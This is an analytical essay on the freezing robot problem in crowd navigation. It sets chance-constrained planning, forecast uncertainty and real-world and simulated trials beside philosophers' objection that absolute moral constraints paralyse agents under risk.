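# The Freezing Robot Problem as a Case of Deontological Paralysis

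## Robots that plan under a collision limit, and moral rules that meet risk

The freezing robot problem occurs when a robot in a crowd stops, or swerves far out of its way, because its software rates every way forward as unsafe, although a person in the same place could get through. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes tests in which a wheeled robot with roughly the bulk of a human torso had to cross six metres of the Chandler dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during lunch. One of the programs tested could only vary the robot's speed along a straight line. When a run with that program began in a thick crowd, the robot hardly moved until the crowd thinned. Trautman remarks that people find it hard to tell whether a robot in that state is switched off or waiting for them.

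Moral philosophers raise a similar-sounding objection to absolute moral rules: a rule that forbids every act that might wrong someone leaves its followers hardly able to act.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, first stated the engineering problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner (the software that picks the robot's path) classes all forward paths as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres to avoid collisions. The term "freezing" covers both responses, even though the robot is still moving in the second. In Trautman's example, people walking shoulder to shoulder would let the robot through, but the planner sends it all the way round them. In one dining-hall run, the detour took the robot into a wall, while recorded tracks show the people in the room slipping between one another.

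Trautman and Krause's definition of the freezing robot problem covers both stopping and unnecessary maneuvers, but later work does not always include both. *TASC* (2026), on service robots, does. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), on guide robots for blind people, mentions only robots that stop although they could go on, and describes this as a continuing challenge. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) reports a "freezing rate", the share of time steps in which the robot's speed falls below a low threshold. A robot that circled the crowd for its whole run would have a low freezing rate, so a low rate is not by itself evidence that a planner has avoided the problem as Trautman and Krause defined it.

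The definition also requires that the robot had a path it could have taken. Trautman calls the behaviour suboptimal because such a path typically exists. A robot that halts in front of a locked door is right to stop and has not frozen in this sense. In the dining hall, the robot was compared with human operators, who steered the same robot across by remote control.

### How a robot plans among people

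*Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mohamed, Ali and Liu, 2025) describes a planner that works in a short loop.

The program projects each detected pedestrian's position forward, assuming that people keep their present speed and direction apart from random jolts. This yields a most likely position for each person and a spread around it. Next, the program generates many candidate movements by adding random changes to the robot's current plan, and simulates where each would take the robot over the next seven seconds. Each candidate gets a score that rises with distance from the goal, and rises steeply if the robot would hit a wall or come too near a person. The new plan is a weighted average of the candidates, in which those with the lowest scores count most.

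The robot carries out only the first thirtieth of a second of that seven-second plan, then takes new sensor readings and plans again. Engineers call this method receding horizon control or model predictive control, and they call the repeated step replanning. The planner in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) looks four seconds ahead and replans twenty times a second. Trautman's robot replanned about ten times a second, which he considered the slowest safe rate. To keep up that rate, his most elaborate planner made forecasts for only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

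Replanning lets the planner correct the later seconds of a plan before the robot reaches them, so no plan has to be right to its end. It also means that a frozen robot is repeatedly deciding to stand still. At ten cycles a second, it runs the calculation 600 times a minute and gets the same answer each time.

### The collision limit and the fallback action

A score alone rarely rules anything out. If a likely collision only adds to a path's cost, a big enough saving elsewhere can make up for it. Many designers therefore add a limit that a path must meet whatever its score:

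P(collision) ≤ δ

Here P(collision) is the planner's estimate of the probability that the robot hits someone, and δ (delta) is the highest probability that the designers accept. The requirement that P(collision) not exceed δ is a collision limit, which engineers call a chance constraint. A path is acceptable, or "feasible" in engineering terms, if it meets this limit and every other limit on the robot, such as the top speed of its motors.

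Designers set δ above zero because guaranteeing no collision is often impractical. De Groot and colleagues contrast the chance constraint with robust optimisation, a stricter method that requires a path that stays clear whatever the people around the robot do. They don't use it because designers often cannot list everything people might do, and a plan that allows for all of it tends to be too cautious to use. Designers who adopt a chance constraint have therefore given up the guarantee of no collision before they choose a value for δ.

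The values of δ differ widely, and each means little until one knows which event it limits. The program that left Trautman's robot standing used 0.3. Mohamed and colleagues use 0.01 for a collision with one pedestrian at one instant. De Groot and colleagues use 0.05 for a collision with anybody at any moment of the four-second plan. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) limits the risk of hitting anybody, but separately at each step. The choice of event affects how much risk the whole plan carries. When de Groot and colleagues simulated a robot among four pedestrians and held the risk to 5 per cent for each person at each step, the probability of a collision somewhere in the plan came to 12.7 per cent.

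The collision limit sets a minimum distance between the robot and a pedestrian's predicted position. Mohamed and colleagues calculate this distance for a robot with a radius of 30 centimetres and a δ of 0.01. If the forecast of the pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of about a metre, the robot must stay 1.72 metres from the person's most likely position. If the variance is a tenth as large, 0.86 metres is enough. In a dense crowd, margins of this size can leave the robot no gap to pass through.

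Their program does not enforce the limit strictly, though. It adds a penalty of 1,000 to a candidate path's score for each step that breaks the limit, so such a path could still be chosen if its other advantages were large enough. A strict limit would rule that path out no matter how much time it saved.

Designers must decide in advance what a robot does when no path meets a strict collision limit. This fallback action is usually stopping. The program in the dining hall is a simple example. It compared speeds from zero to 0.3 metres per second, rejected every speed with a collision probability above 0.3, and chose the fastest that remained. If none remained, it chose zero, even though zero was one of the speeds it had just rejected, so stopping was exempt from the limit.

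Other planners have more elaborate fallbacks. The planner of de Groot and colleagues returns to a safe plan from an earlier round of the same calculation if there is one and otherwise slows the robot down. In *CoCoNav* (2026), the program checks its finished plan and switches to a certified fallback policy if the plan fails. In either case, it carries out only the first command before planning again. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) departs further from the usual pattern. It gives an automated car a "maximum acceptable risk", so the car stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would exceed the maximum, but it lets the car take a path above the maximum when there is no other option. A robot that stops when it runs out of acceptable paths therefore does so because its designers chose that response.

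### Moral constraints, and the step from certainty to risk

Moral philosophers study prohibitions with a similar structure. They usually contrast them with consequentialism, the view that only the results of a choice make it right or wrong, so that enough benefit can justify any harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* sets out a standard case against this view. Five of a surgeon's patients will die unless they get new organs, and a sixth, who is healthy, could supply them all but would die as a result. If the choice has no other consequences, a consequentialist has to say that the surgeon should kill the sixth patient. Most people think he must not. Deontologists, who judge choices by whether they conform to duties, explain that reaction by a moral constraint, which is a prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when the act would do more good than harm.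 This constraint holds even when breaking it would reduce the total number of killings, so the surgeon may not kill even to stop other people from committing several killings of the same sort.

Deontologists disagree about how much good, if any, could outweigh a constraint. Absolutists hold that for some constraints no amount is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moral norms on this view as having "absolute force and not merely great weight". Threshold deontologists hold that a constraint applies until the consequences of keeping it become dire enough. They might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but permit it to save a thousand. The difference between a strict limit and a very large penalty in a robot's planner resembles the difference between absolutism and a theory that gives killing a great but finite weight.

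The surgeon knows what his knife will do, but most people usually don't have that kind of knowledge about their acts, and the absolutist's rule is incomplete without it. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* shows this with two cases. In the first, we can secure a society's future happiness by bringing about the continuing torture of an innocent child. In the second, we can secure it by running a risk that we cause a child to be tortured. Someone may be quite sure that the first is forbidden whatever the gain, but that verdict entails nothing about the second. "Never torture a child" forbids a kind of act, and taking a one-in-a-million chance that a child ends up tortured is a different act, which the rule as written doesn't cover.

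To reach a verdict, the absolutist must add what Lee-Stronach calls a moral decision rule, which determines what is permissible given the possible outcomes of each option and their probabilities. A rule that forbids only acts certain to violate the constraint would never forbid anything, because nobody is ever wholly certain. A rule that forbids any chance of a violation faces the paralysis objection. An intermediate rule forbids an act when the probability of a violation exceeds a fixed threshold. This rule has the same form as P(collision) ≤ δ.

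The added rule may need to depend on more than probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a runaway trolley about to kill five people and a nearby mining crew that could set off dynamite. In one case, the blast might knock a heavy man into the trolley's path, where his body would stop it. In the other, the blast is equally likely to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one worker. If the blast has either effect, one person dies and five are saved. The encyclopedia treats the second detonation as permissible but leaves the first an open question, because the man's body would be the means of saving the others. A plain collision limit can't make this distinction because it depends only on the probability of a collision, not on how the harm would come about.

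The difficulty extends beyond deaths. In the encyclopedia's other example, a man goes for a drive to enjoy the scenery, which slightly raises the chance that traffic will make him miss a lunch he had promised to attend. If constraints cover promises, a decision rule for risk has to cover that drive too.

### One failure or two

A robot planning under a strict collision limit resembles a person who accepts an absolute moral constraint. The robot chooses the best path among those that meet the limit and rejects any path that exceeds it, however fast. The person may pursue whatever good she likes, as long as she doesn't break the constraint. If every option carries some risk, both may have no permissible option.

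However, the similarity between the two problems does not show that they have the same cause. The robot's limit is defined in probabilities and allows some risk by design, whereas the moral rule doesn't cover risk until somebody extends it. The robot also depends on a forecast of what the people around it will do, and the forecast may be poor. If the forecast is what stops the robot, the freezing may be due more to bad prediction than to rules.

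No published work seems to compare the freezing robot problem with the philosophers' objection to absolute constraints. The closest engineering work is *The Irrational Machine* (2025), which treats "paralysis" as one of several robot neuroses, in which a robot keeps planning but never moves. This can happen, for instance, when a safety monitor forbids slightly risky ground while a timer penalises detours and an energy manager discourages starting from rest. The paper notes that a long delay can itself allow harm under the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. It does not discuss the objection to absolute constraints, and its typical case is a conflict between several demands, whereas the robot in the dining hall had trouble with only one.

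Engineers have tried to get the robot moving by relaxing the collision limit, letting the robot take the least bad path, relying on people to make way, or counting only the collisions for which the robot would be to blame. Each of these technical changes implies a view about what people owe one another, such as how much risk a machine's owner may impose on a passer-by who never agreed to it, or whether that passer-by ought to step aside. The question is therefore whether the frozen robot and the paralysed agent fail for the same reason, and, if they do, whether what frees the robot would also be defensible as a change to a moral rule.

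## How a collision limit can rule out every path

A collision limit above zero allows some risk, but it can still rule out every path for either of two reasons. The planner's predictions of where people will be may be so uncertain that even a wide gap looks too risky. Or the predictions may be exact, but the gap may be too narrow unless somebody steps aside, and the planner doesn't predict that anyone will. Better information solves only the first problem, which matters when asking whether the robot stops because of a bad forecast or because of its rule.

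### The uncertainty explosion

A planner measures where people are now, but it has to avoid where they will be several seconds from now. Trautman starts from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects that alternates between predicting a position and correcting the prediction with a new measurement. In the prediction step, the uncertainty about a person changes as follows:

Σ(t+1) = A Σ(t) Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ

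Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances of the person's position and velocity and the correlation between the two errors. The matrix A advances the person's estimated position and velocity by one time step, assuming constant velocity, and Aᵀ is its transpose. W is the size of the random changes in the person's movement, and F determines how those changes affect the motion.

The spread grows even without random changes. If the planner has a person's speed slightly wrong, its error about their position gets larger every second. Along one direction, with W set to zero and with unrelated starting errors in position and velocity, the recursion reduces to

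σ(t)² = σₚ² + (σᵥt)²

where σ(t) is the standard deviation of the position after t seconds, σₚ is its starting value and σᵥ is the standard deviation of the velocity.

The planner has no future measurements to shrink Σ again, so it repeats the prediction step without correction, and the spread widens at every step. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes the result as an "uncertainty explosion", in which the combined forecasts for nearby people block every movement open to the robot.

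A collision limit can rule out every path even when no people are nearby. *Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, and Uncertain Environments* (Du Toit, 2010) describes a simulated robot driving ten metres alongside a wall, 75 centimetres away from it. The robot's position was uncertain, and the planner allowed at most a 1 per cent chance of crossing the wall's edge at each step. To meet that limit, the robot's expected position must stay at least 2.33 standard deviations from the wall, so 75 centimetres is enough only while the standard deviation is below 32 centimetres. With Du Toit's settings, the forecast standard deviation exceeds that value between two and two and a half seconds ahead. The plan therefore bent away from the wall and never reached the goal. The planner also could not keep the robot at the goal once it got there, although nothing was approaching it.

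### From spread to probability

To apply the limit, the planner has to convert these spreads into a probability of collision. Trautman uses an approximation, which for a single moment on a flat floor is

P(collision) ≈ Aε × 1 / (2π√|Σᴿ + Σⁱ|) × exp(−½ (μᴿ − μⁱ)ᵀ (Σᴿ + Σⁱ)⁻¹ (μᴿ − μⁱ))

The most likely positions of the robot and of person i are μᴿ and μⁱ, and Σᴿ and Σⁱ are now the covariances of those positions alone. The vertical bars denote a determinant, which here measures how much floor the combined spread covers. Aε is the area of the robot, and everything after it is the probability density of the robot and the person being at the same point. In the dining hall, Trautman used this formula to choose which five people to forecast and to reject speeds in the straight-line program.

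The formula assumes that the robot is small enough for the probability density to be the same all over it. For real bodies the error can be large. Suppose a person's most likely position is one metre away, the combined variance is 0.1 square metres in each direction, and a collision means that the two centres come within half a metre of each other. The formula gives a risk of 0.8 per cent, while the exact figure is 3.5 per cent. When the distance and the variance are both small, the formula can give a probability above one.

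The formula comes from *Robotic Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, Uncertain Environments* (Du Toit and Burdick, 2010), but Du Toit and Burdick did not rely on it for bodies of realistic size. They instead simulated collisions between discs with a radius of half a metre and tabulated how far apart the centres must be to satisfy a 1 per cent limit. The discs touch when their centres are one metre apart. The required distance is 1.02 metres, barely beyond contact, when the combined variance is 0.01 square metres, and it rises to 2.77 metres when the variance is one square metre.

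### A gap two metres wide

Suppose a robot aims for the midpoint between two people who are two metres apart, so that each is one metre to its side. A collision means a sideways separation of less than half a metre when the robot passes between them. The planner knows each person's sideways position to within a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and their sideways velocity to within 0.3 metres per second. By the recursion above, the spread after t seconds is

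σ(t) = √(0.1² + (0.3t)²) metres

For one person, the risk is the share of a bell curve, centred one metre away, that falls within half a metre of the robot:

p(t) = Φ(−0.5/σ(t)) − Φ(−1.5/σ(t))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors about the two people are independent, the risk of hitting at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)².

After one second, σ is 0.316 metres and p is 5.7 per cent, which makes the joint risk 11 per cent. After three seconds, σ is 0.906 metres, p is 24 per cent and the joint risk is 42 per cent. The last column of the table gives the gap width needed to keep the joint risk at 1 per cent.

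| Time until the robot reaches the gap | Spread of each person's position | Joint risk in a 2 m gap | Gap needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10 m | below 0.0001% | 1.5 m |
| 0.55 s | 0.19 m | just under 1% | 2.0 m |
| 1 s | 0.32 m | 11% | 2.6 m |
| 2 s | 0.61 m | 36% | 4.1 m |
| 3 s | 0.91 m | 42% | 5.6 m |

Under a 1 per cent limit, the robot can therefore use this gap only if it can reach it within about 0.55 seconds. Trautman's robot, which has a top speed of 0.3 metres per second, can travel 17 centimetres in that time. Raising the limit to 30 per cent allows about 1.7 seconds, enough to travel half a metre. Neither person has done anything to close the gap, and if both keep walking as expected, the robot would pass each of them with half a metre to spare.

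For these two people, the risk peaks at about 43 per cent after 3.2 seconds and then falls, because by then each of them could be almost anywhere. In a crowd, though, other people might have moved into the space. Once the forecasts contain no information about where anyone is, the chance that somebody is within half a metre of a given spot depends only on crowd density. At one person per square metre, it is 54 per cent. A 1 per cent limit would then allow the robot to stand on that spot only if the density were below one person per 78 square metres.

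*Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* presents the chance constraint as a way to make planners less likely to freeze, but a robot that finds only 17 centimetres of acceptable path will still freeze in most rooms.

### Counting on future measurements

Du Toit and Burdick tackled the growing spread directly. A planner that looks six seconds ahead will take many measurements in that time. It can't predict their values, but it can predict roughly how much they will reduce the spread. In a Kalman filter with linear motion and normally distributed errors, the measured value affects only the centre of the forecast, and the reduction in spread depends on the quality of the sensor.

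Their planner therefore assumes that each future measurement will match its most likely value. Each assumed measurement leaves the centre of the forecast unchanged but shrinks the spread as a real one would, so the spread levels off instead of growing indefinitely. If the planner in the two-metre example could hold σ at 10 centimetres, the joint risk would stay below one in a million however far away the gap was.

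In one of Du Toit and Burdick's simulations, two people walked towards the robot from twelve metres away, four metres apart. If nobody changed speed, the robot would meet them after six seconds. Without future measurements, the combined variance reaches about 3.3 square metres by then, for which their table requires somewhere between 2.8 and 4.2 metres from each person. Passing between them would leave the robot only two metres from each, so the ordinary planner steered it around both people, while the new planner steered it between them.

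Du Toit and Burdick then ran 200 simulations in which two people crossed the robot's route from opposite sides. The new planner found a shorter path in 72 per cent of the runs, and the average path length fell from 14.6 to 13.5 metres. These are modest gains in a nearly empty space. In both tests, they assumed that the people did not react to the robot.

The method protects pedestrians only if the robot will still have time to act on a measurement taken half a second from now. Du Toit simulated a robot that needed two time steps to respond while its planner assumed one. The robot followed the agent in front of it too aggressively, and then could not keep the required three-metre separation. Small spreads are also dangerous if people are less predictable than the planner assumes. *CoCoNav* deals with this by adjusting its error bounds while the robot is running, based on the errors in its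 recent forecasts.

### When the forecast is perfect

Now suppose the two people are 0.8 metres apart and the planner knows exactly where they will be. The robot has to stay half a metre from each, so it needs a gap of at least one metre. The probability of a collision is 100 per cent, and no measurement will lower it. If each person moved ten centimetres to the side, the robot could get through. But the planner uses independent prediction, which forecasts people's movements without accounting for how they will react to the robot, so the predicted gap stays the same whatever action the planner considers.

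With perfect knowledge, every path has a collision probability of either zero or one, so a limit of 1 per cent rejects the same paths as a limit of 99 per cent. Designers can get a robot moving again by raising the limit if uncertainty has frozen it. But if the robot is frozen by a narrow gap it has forecast perfectly, they would have to let it plan a path that is certain to end in a collision.

Something like this may explain why the dining-hall program hardly moved until the crowd thinned. It forecast people's positions only about half a second ahead, roughly the time the robot needed to stop. In that time, the spread in the example above grows from 10 to only 18 centimetres, and the program's risk limit was 30 per cent. People standing in its single lane are a more likely cause of the standstill than an uncertainty explosion.

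Trautman generalises the point with a proof. His planner gives each robot path a cost, made up of its length plus penalties for colliding with people. Ordinarily the planner averages this cost over everything that people might do. Trautman assumes instead that it knows the true path of each of the n people, z₁ to zₙ. The average then reduces to a single value:

J(robot path) = c(robot path, z₁, …, zₙ)

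The people's paths are now fixed lines across the floor, and the robot must move through the space that is left. As the number of people, n, increases in a room of fixed size, less space is free. Trautman concludes that the cost of even the best path rises without bound. He adds that uncertainty can only worsen the problem, because each person might then be anywhere in a larger area of the floor. A planner with ordinary forecasts must therefore face the same problem.

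### What the proof assumes

Part of the proof holds. If everyone else's path stays fixed, adding a person cannot lower the cost of any robot path, so the lowest cost cannot fall.

The claim that the lowest cost rises without bound also assumes that a fixed area can hold an unlimited number of people, whereas a real room fills up, and that the penalties for hitting each person add up. If the planner instead applied the same penalty however many people the robot hit, the lowest cost could never exceed the length of the direct path plus that penalty.

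A more basic difficulty is that a high cost does not by itself stop a robot, which will drive through the crowd if standing still costs more. Rising costs freeze the robot only if staying put has a low cost or the planner has a strict collision limit. With a strict limit, the argument does not depend on infinite crowds or infinite costs, because a finite number of people in the wrong places can close every gap.

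Trautman's remark about uncertainty holds on average but not in every case. In the 0.8-metre gap, a planner that knows everything calculates that a collision is certain. A planner with the three-second spread from the earlier example calculates a risk of only 62 per cent, because the people might turn out to be further apart than expected. The careful version of the claim appears in the slides for Trautman and Patel (2020), *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. A planner that could see the future would choose the best path for each possible future. An ordinary planner has to choose before it knows which future will happen, so it can't do better on average. If a planner with perfect foresight still does too badly on average in a dense crowd, an ordinary planner must too.

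The proof also counts people without regard to how they are moving. *Avoiding Dense and Dynamic Obstacles in Enclosed Spaces* (2021) simulated a robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. When the robot moved with the crowd, density had a negligible effect on it. Against the flow, it slowed down above about 0.02 people per square metre and had to travel much further above 0.1. Gaps also open and close over time, so a robot with no path now may soon have one. In simulations for *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a planner that anticipated people's movements had no collisions in 300 trials, partly because it sometimes waited for the space ahead to clear. Its paths in the densest crowds averaged 18.75 metres, against 14.43 for a planner that used only people's current positions.

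The proof's most important assumption is that each person has one true path, which the planner could in principle know before the robot moves. If people react to the robot, their paths depend on what it does, so "perfect prediction" in the proof means perfect knowledge of people who ignore the robot. Trautman recognises this, calls the planning problem "ill-posed" in this form, and proposes joint prediction, a forecast of people and robot together in which each adjusts to the others. The proof supports only the conditional claim that if nobody makes way, a sufficiently dense crowd leaves no acceptable path, however good the forecast.

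### Where better forecasts stop helping

The two-metre example shows how much a better forecast can achieve. Under a 1 per cent limit, the gap between two people must be at least about

1 metre + 5.15σ

wide. The 5.15σ is the allowance for uncertainty, and better sensors, better models of walking and Du Toit and Burdick's future measurements all reduce it. None of them reduces the one metre, which comes from the size of the bodies. In a sparse crowd most gaps are wider than that and better forecasts make more of them usable. In a dense crowd many are narrower, and forecasting can't help with those.

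Bounding uncertainty prevented a needless detour in Du Toit and Burdick's scenario where two people approached four metres apart, so Trautman and Patel overstate their case when they write that "bounding uncertainty cannot prevent freezing robot behavior". In his thesis, Trautman makes the more defensible claim that better independent forecasts solve the problem only below some threshold of crowd density, though he doesn't specify the threshold in his proof.

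If people stood in a square grid, one metre apart, the density would be one person per square metre, and a robot that had to keep half a metre from everyone would only just fit between them. Random crowds leave some larger gaps. *Active Brownian particles moving in a random Lorentz gas* (2016), a physics paper on particles that propel themselves among fixed obstacles, gives the density at which the free space between randomly placed discs breaks up into separate pockets. For a collision distance of half a metre, this works out at about 1.4 people per square metre. Doubling that distance to one metre, the minimum between the centres of Du Toit and Burdick's larger discs, lowers the threshold to 0.36. Both thresholds assume that people stand still at random positions, so they are at best a guide to a moving crowd. A row of people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor at a much lower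 average density.

Robots run into trouble well below 1.4 people per square metre. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) objects to treating freezing as a problem only in extremely dense crowds, and cites a threefold loss of performance between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. Some of that loss may come from poor forecasts, and better forecasts should recover that part. *Frozone* (2020) steers the robot away from areas where pedestrians are likely to trap it, without assuming that they will cooperate. It aims only to make freezing rarer in crowds of up to one person per square metre, and accepts that beyond a certain density freezing is hard to avoid entirely unless people help.

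Tests of better forecasters have had mixed results. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) tested a learned forecasting model on a self-balancing robot while people walked around it in a laboratory. The model remained accurate on the real robot, but the robot navigated no more safely or efficiently than when it assumed that everyone would keep a constant velocity. Replanning may be part of the reason, since a robot that acts only on the first moments of each plan gains little from better forecasts of the later ones. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Aslam, Derajic and colleagues, 2025), a learned model cut forecasting errors by up to 76 per cent at low densities and made the robot safer and smoother in crowded scenes. On the real robot, however, it also produced broader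 and more cautious forecasts, which would rule out more paths under a strict collision limit.

In the *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025) experiments, the robot navigated best with a model that forecast people's movements jointly, even though that model was not consistently more accurate than the other learned forecasters. The paper suggests from this result that joint prediction matters in crowds and that the usual measures of forecasting accuracy may be a poor guide to how well a robot will navigate.

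## What tests of robots in real crowds found

The first extensive trial of joint prediction among real people took place in the Caltech dining hall. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues report attempting around 800 runs over about three months and give results for 488. They describe these 488 runs as completed, but the totals for each planner add up to 488 only if they include runs that the operator stopped early for safety.

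In each run the robot had to cross six metres at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so the crossing would have taken 20 seconds even in an empty room. Between five and thirty people were usually there for lunch. They had no instructions on how to behave, though signs at the doors warned of filming and a robot. Three pairs of ceiling cameras tracked their positions. People hardly noticed the team's early design, a low base with one camera arm, once the crowd exceeded 0.3 people per square metre. The team then built the robot up to the size of a torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

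The team tested four planners and compared them with six people who steered the robot by remote control, for 85 runs in all.

### The planner that stopped

The simplest of the four, the reactive planner, is the straight-line program described earlier. In each cycle, it forecast people's positions half a second ahead and considered speeds in steps of 0.05 metres per second. It rejected any speed with a collision probability above 0.3 and chose the fastest that remained, or zero if none did.

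A limit of 0.3 is lax, thirty times the one that Mohamed and colleagues use. Trautman and colleagues tuned their limit to be "maximally aggressive yet always safe", so it is better read as a setting that worked than as a judgement that a 30 per cent chance of hitting someone is tolerable.

The probabilities were also approximate, because the planner used the formula that treats the robot as very small. At close range, this formula can badly understate the risk. Suppose a collision means coming within half a metre, centre to centre, and the combined spread is 18 centimetres, as in the earlier example after half a second. At an expected distance of 41 centimetres, the formula gives a probability of 30 per cent, but the exact figure is about 62 per cent. On those assumptions, the planner could accept a speed at which a collision was more likely than not.

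Even so, the robot froze. Trautman writes that it "almost never moved forward" while the crowd was dense, and that it set off only once people had left. The team recorded no run with the reactive planner at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre, and they conclude that the planner could make no progress through a denser crowd. Because that average includes the quieter minutes after the wait, the crowd at the start of a run could have been much denser. Crossing times for the other planners and the human drivers rose roughly in proportion to density, while the reactive planner's rose faster.

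This planner probably had trouble partly because it could not steer round a person in its lane, as a human driver could with the same robot. The team deliberately kept it simple to see how much the most basic design could do, so its results are weak evidence about reactive planners that can turn. One clear merit was that the operator never had to intervene to prevent a collision.

### Planners that could steer

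The other three planners could take any route across the floor. One used independent prediction, and the other two used joint prediction, which accounts for people making room for the robot. The independent planner and only one of the two joint planners considered several places each diner might be heading, such as the pizza counter or the soda fountain.

The team counted a run as unsafe if the operator had to make an emergency stop. The table gives the number of unsafe runs, in total and at higher densities. The middle range covers roughly 0.4 to 0.8 people per square metre.

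| Planner | All runs | Middle range | Above about 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prediction, several destinations | 80 of 126 (63%) | 48 of 58 (83%) | 15 of 16 |
| Joint prediction, one destination | 25 of 89 (28%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 14 |
| Joint prediction, several destinations | 21 of 108 (19%) | 8 of 29 (28%) | 5 of 5 |

The planners did not face the same mix of crowds, so the totals alone could mislead. But the planners rank in the same order in the middle range, where the gap between independent prediction and the better joint planner is even wider in percentage points. The joint planner with only one destination per person also did better than the independent planner with several. This suggests allowing for people's reactions helped more than forecasting in finer detail where each person was going.

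The independent planner was dangerous because it rarely rated any path through the middle of the crowd as safe. It tried instead to creep round the edge of the room, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to follow a wall without nearly hitting it. Trautman counts this as a form of the freezing robot problem, whose definition includes needless evasive moves. The planner was not especially slow in the runs it finished, but in most of those the diners happened to leave an opening, so it did not need anyone to move.

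The joint planners sometimes stopped the robot as well. If a collision was imminent, they set its forward speed to zero but let it turn on the spot while it searched for a clear path. One diner noticed this and kept stepping around to stay in front of the robot, and the team called this the "robot dance".

Above about 0.8 people per square metre, every planner that could steer failed in most of its runs, and the best one failed in all five. The conference paper nevertheless says that this planner performed comparably with human drivers at densities near one person per square metre. That can be true, at most, of its crossing times. The team treats it as true by definition that the drivers never needed an emergency stop, and did not measure this. The drivers found the robot extremely hard to steer at those densities.

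### How far to trust the dining-hall results

The measure of safety depended on one man's judgement. Trautman followed the robot in every run and stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither seemed to be trying to avoid a collision. He had also designed the two joint planners he was judging. He acknowledges that having him a few metres away probably affected how the crowd behaved, and he tried to keep his presence the same for every planner. Since he stopped the robot before it could hit anything, nobody knows how many of the 126 unsafe runs across the three planners would have ended in a collision.

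The results also depend on the room. Its usable floor was only about two and a half metres wide, and the thesis's emergency-stop rule covers walls as well as people. In an open square, the independent planner's detours might have slowed it down without making it unsafe. About 300 attempted runs are also missing from the results, which could change the comparison if more are missing for some planners than for others.

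The difference between 83 and 28 per cent is probably too large for these problems to explain fully. But it comes from one slow robot in one room, more than a decade ago. Planners have changed a great deal since then, and many now learn in simulation by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

### How often newer planners freeze in simulation

*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five planners on the same 500 test episodes, built from recordings of real pedestrians. ORCA is a classical method in which each party is supposed to do half the avoiding. SARL and CrowdAttn are learned planners. MPC plans a short distance ahead, and HiCrowd adds a learned component that picks a group of people for the robot to follow. A run counted as a timeout if the robot took more than three times as long as it would need to go straight to the goal.

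| Planner | Timeouts, people react to the robot | Timeouts, people ignore it | Collisions, people ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 23% | 13% | 26% |
| SARL | 22% | 5% | 71% |
| MPC | 2% | 15% | 9% |
| CrowdAttn | 0% | 1% | 44% |
| HiCrowd | 0% | 0% | 12% |

No planner hit anyone when the simulated people reacted to the robot. When they ignored it, SARL's timeouts fell from 22 to 5 per cent, but this was no improvement, because a collision ends an episode before the robot can time out.

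A robot can also time out by wandering, which a count of stationary moments would miss. With people who reacted, ORCA timed out in almost a quarter of the episodes, yet the robot stood still for at most slightly over 1 per cent of the time. Its average path was 40 metres long, compared with 19 for HiCrowd, so much of its trouble came from wandering.

Some learned planners rarely time out. In 30,000 simulated episodes, the planner in *TASC* timed out in fewer than 0.5 per cent at every crowd size tested, but its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5 per cent with five people in the room to 17.4 per cent with ten. Its designers had penalised a timeout as heavily as a collision during training, which they name as a likely reason the robot seldom waited. When they added a rule that halted the robot whenever a collision might be less than two seconds away, timeouts with ten people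 rose to 14 per cent. *TASC* also quotes results for an older learned planner, MODSRL, whose timeout rate reached 38.2 per cent with 15 people in randomly arranged surroundings.

These crowds were sparse. Ten people in *TASC*'s ten-by-ten-metre room is a density of 0.1 people per square metre, less than a fifth of the density at which the reactive planner failed in the dining hall. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* reports that six of the ten earlier methods it lists had been evaluated at no more than 0.1 people per square metre.

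The paper's own tests went up to 2.33 people per square metre. At that density, its learned planner reached the goal without touching anyone in 86 per cent of episodes and was nearly stationary for less than 1 per cent of the time. ORCA succeeded in 75 per cent and froze more, even though it had everyone's exact position and speed. Two older learned planners, one of them SARL, succeeded in 10 and 12 per cent. The arena was only three metres square, though, so the trips were short. The previous section estimated that people standing still at random positions would block every route at 1.4 per square metre if the robot had to stay half a metre from each of them. The success rate at 2.33 therefore depends heavily on how slim the simulated people are and how they move.

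### Robots among real people since 2025

Field studies report few comparable numbers. The most useful come from *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026), in which six blind people walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot during opening hours, once a week for three weeks. The robot announced when it had stopped for a person or an object. It gave 190 of these alerts, not counting those for obstacles the researchers had staged. On 39 occasions the user was stuck for a long time or decided not to wait and stepped in, for example by having the robot ask people to move.

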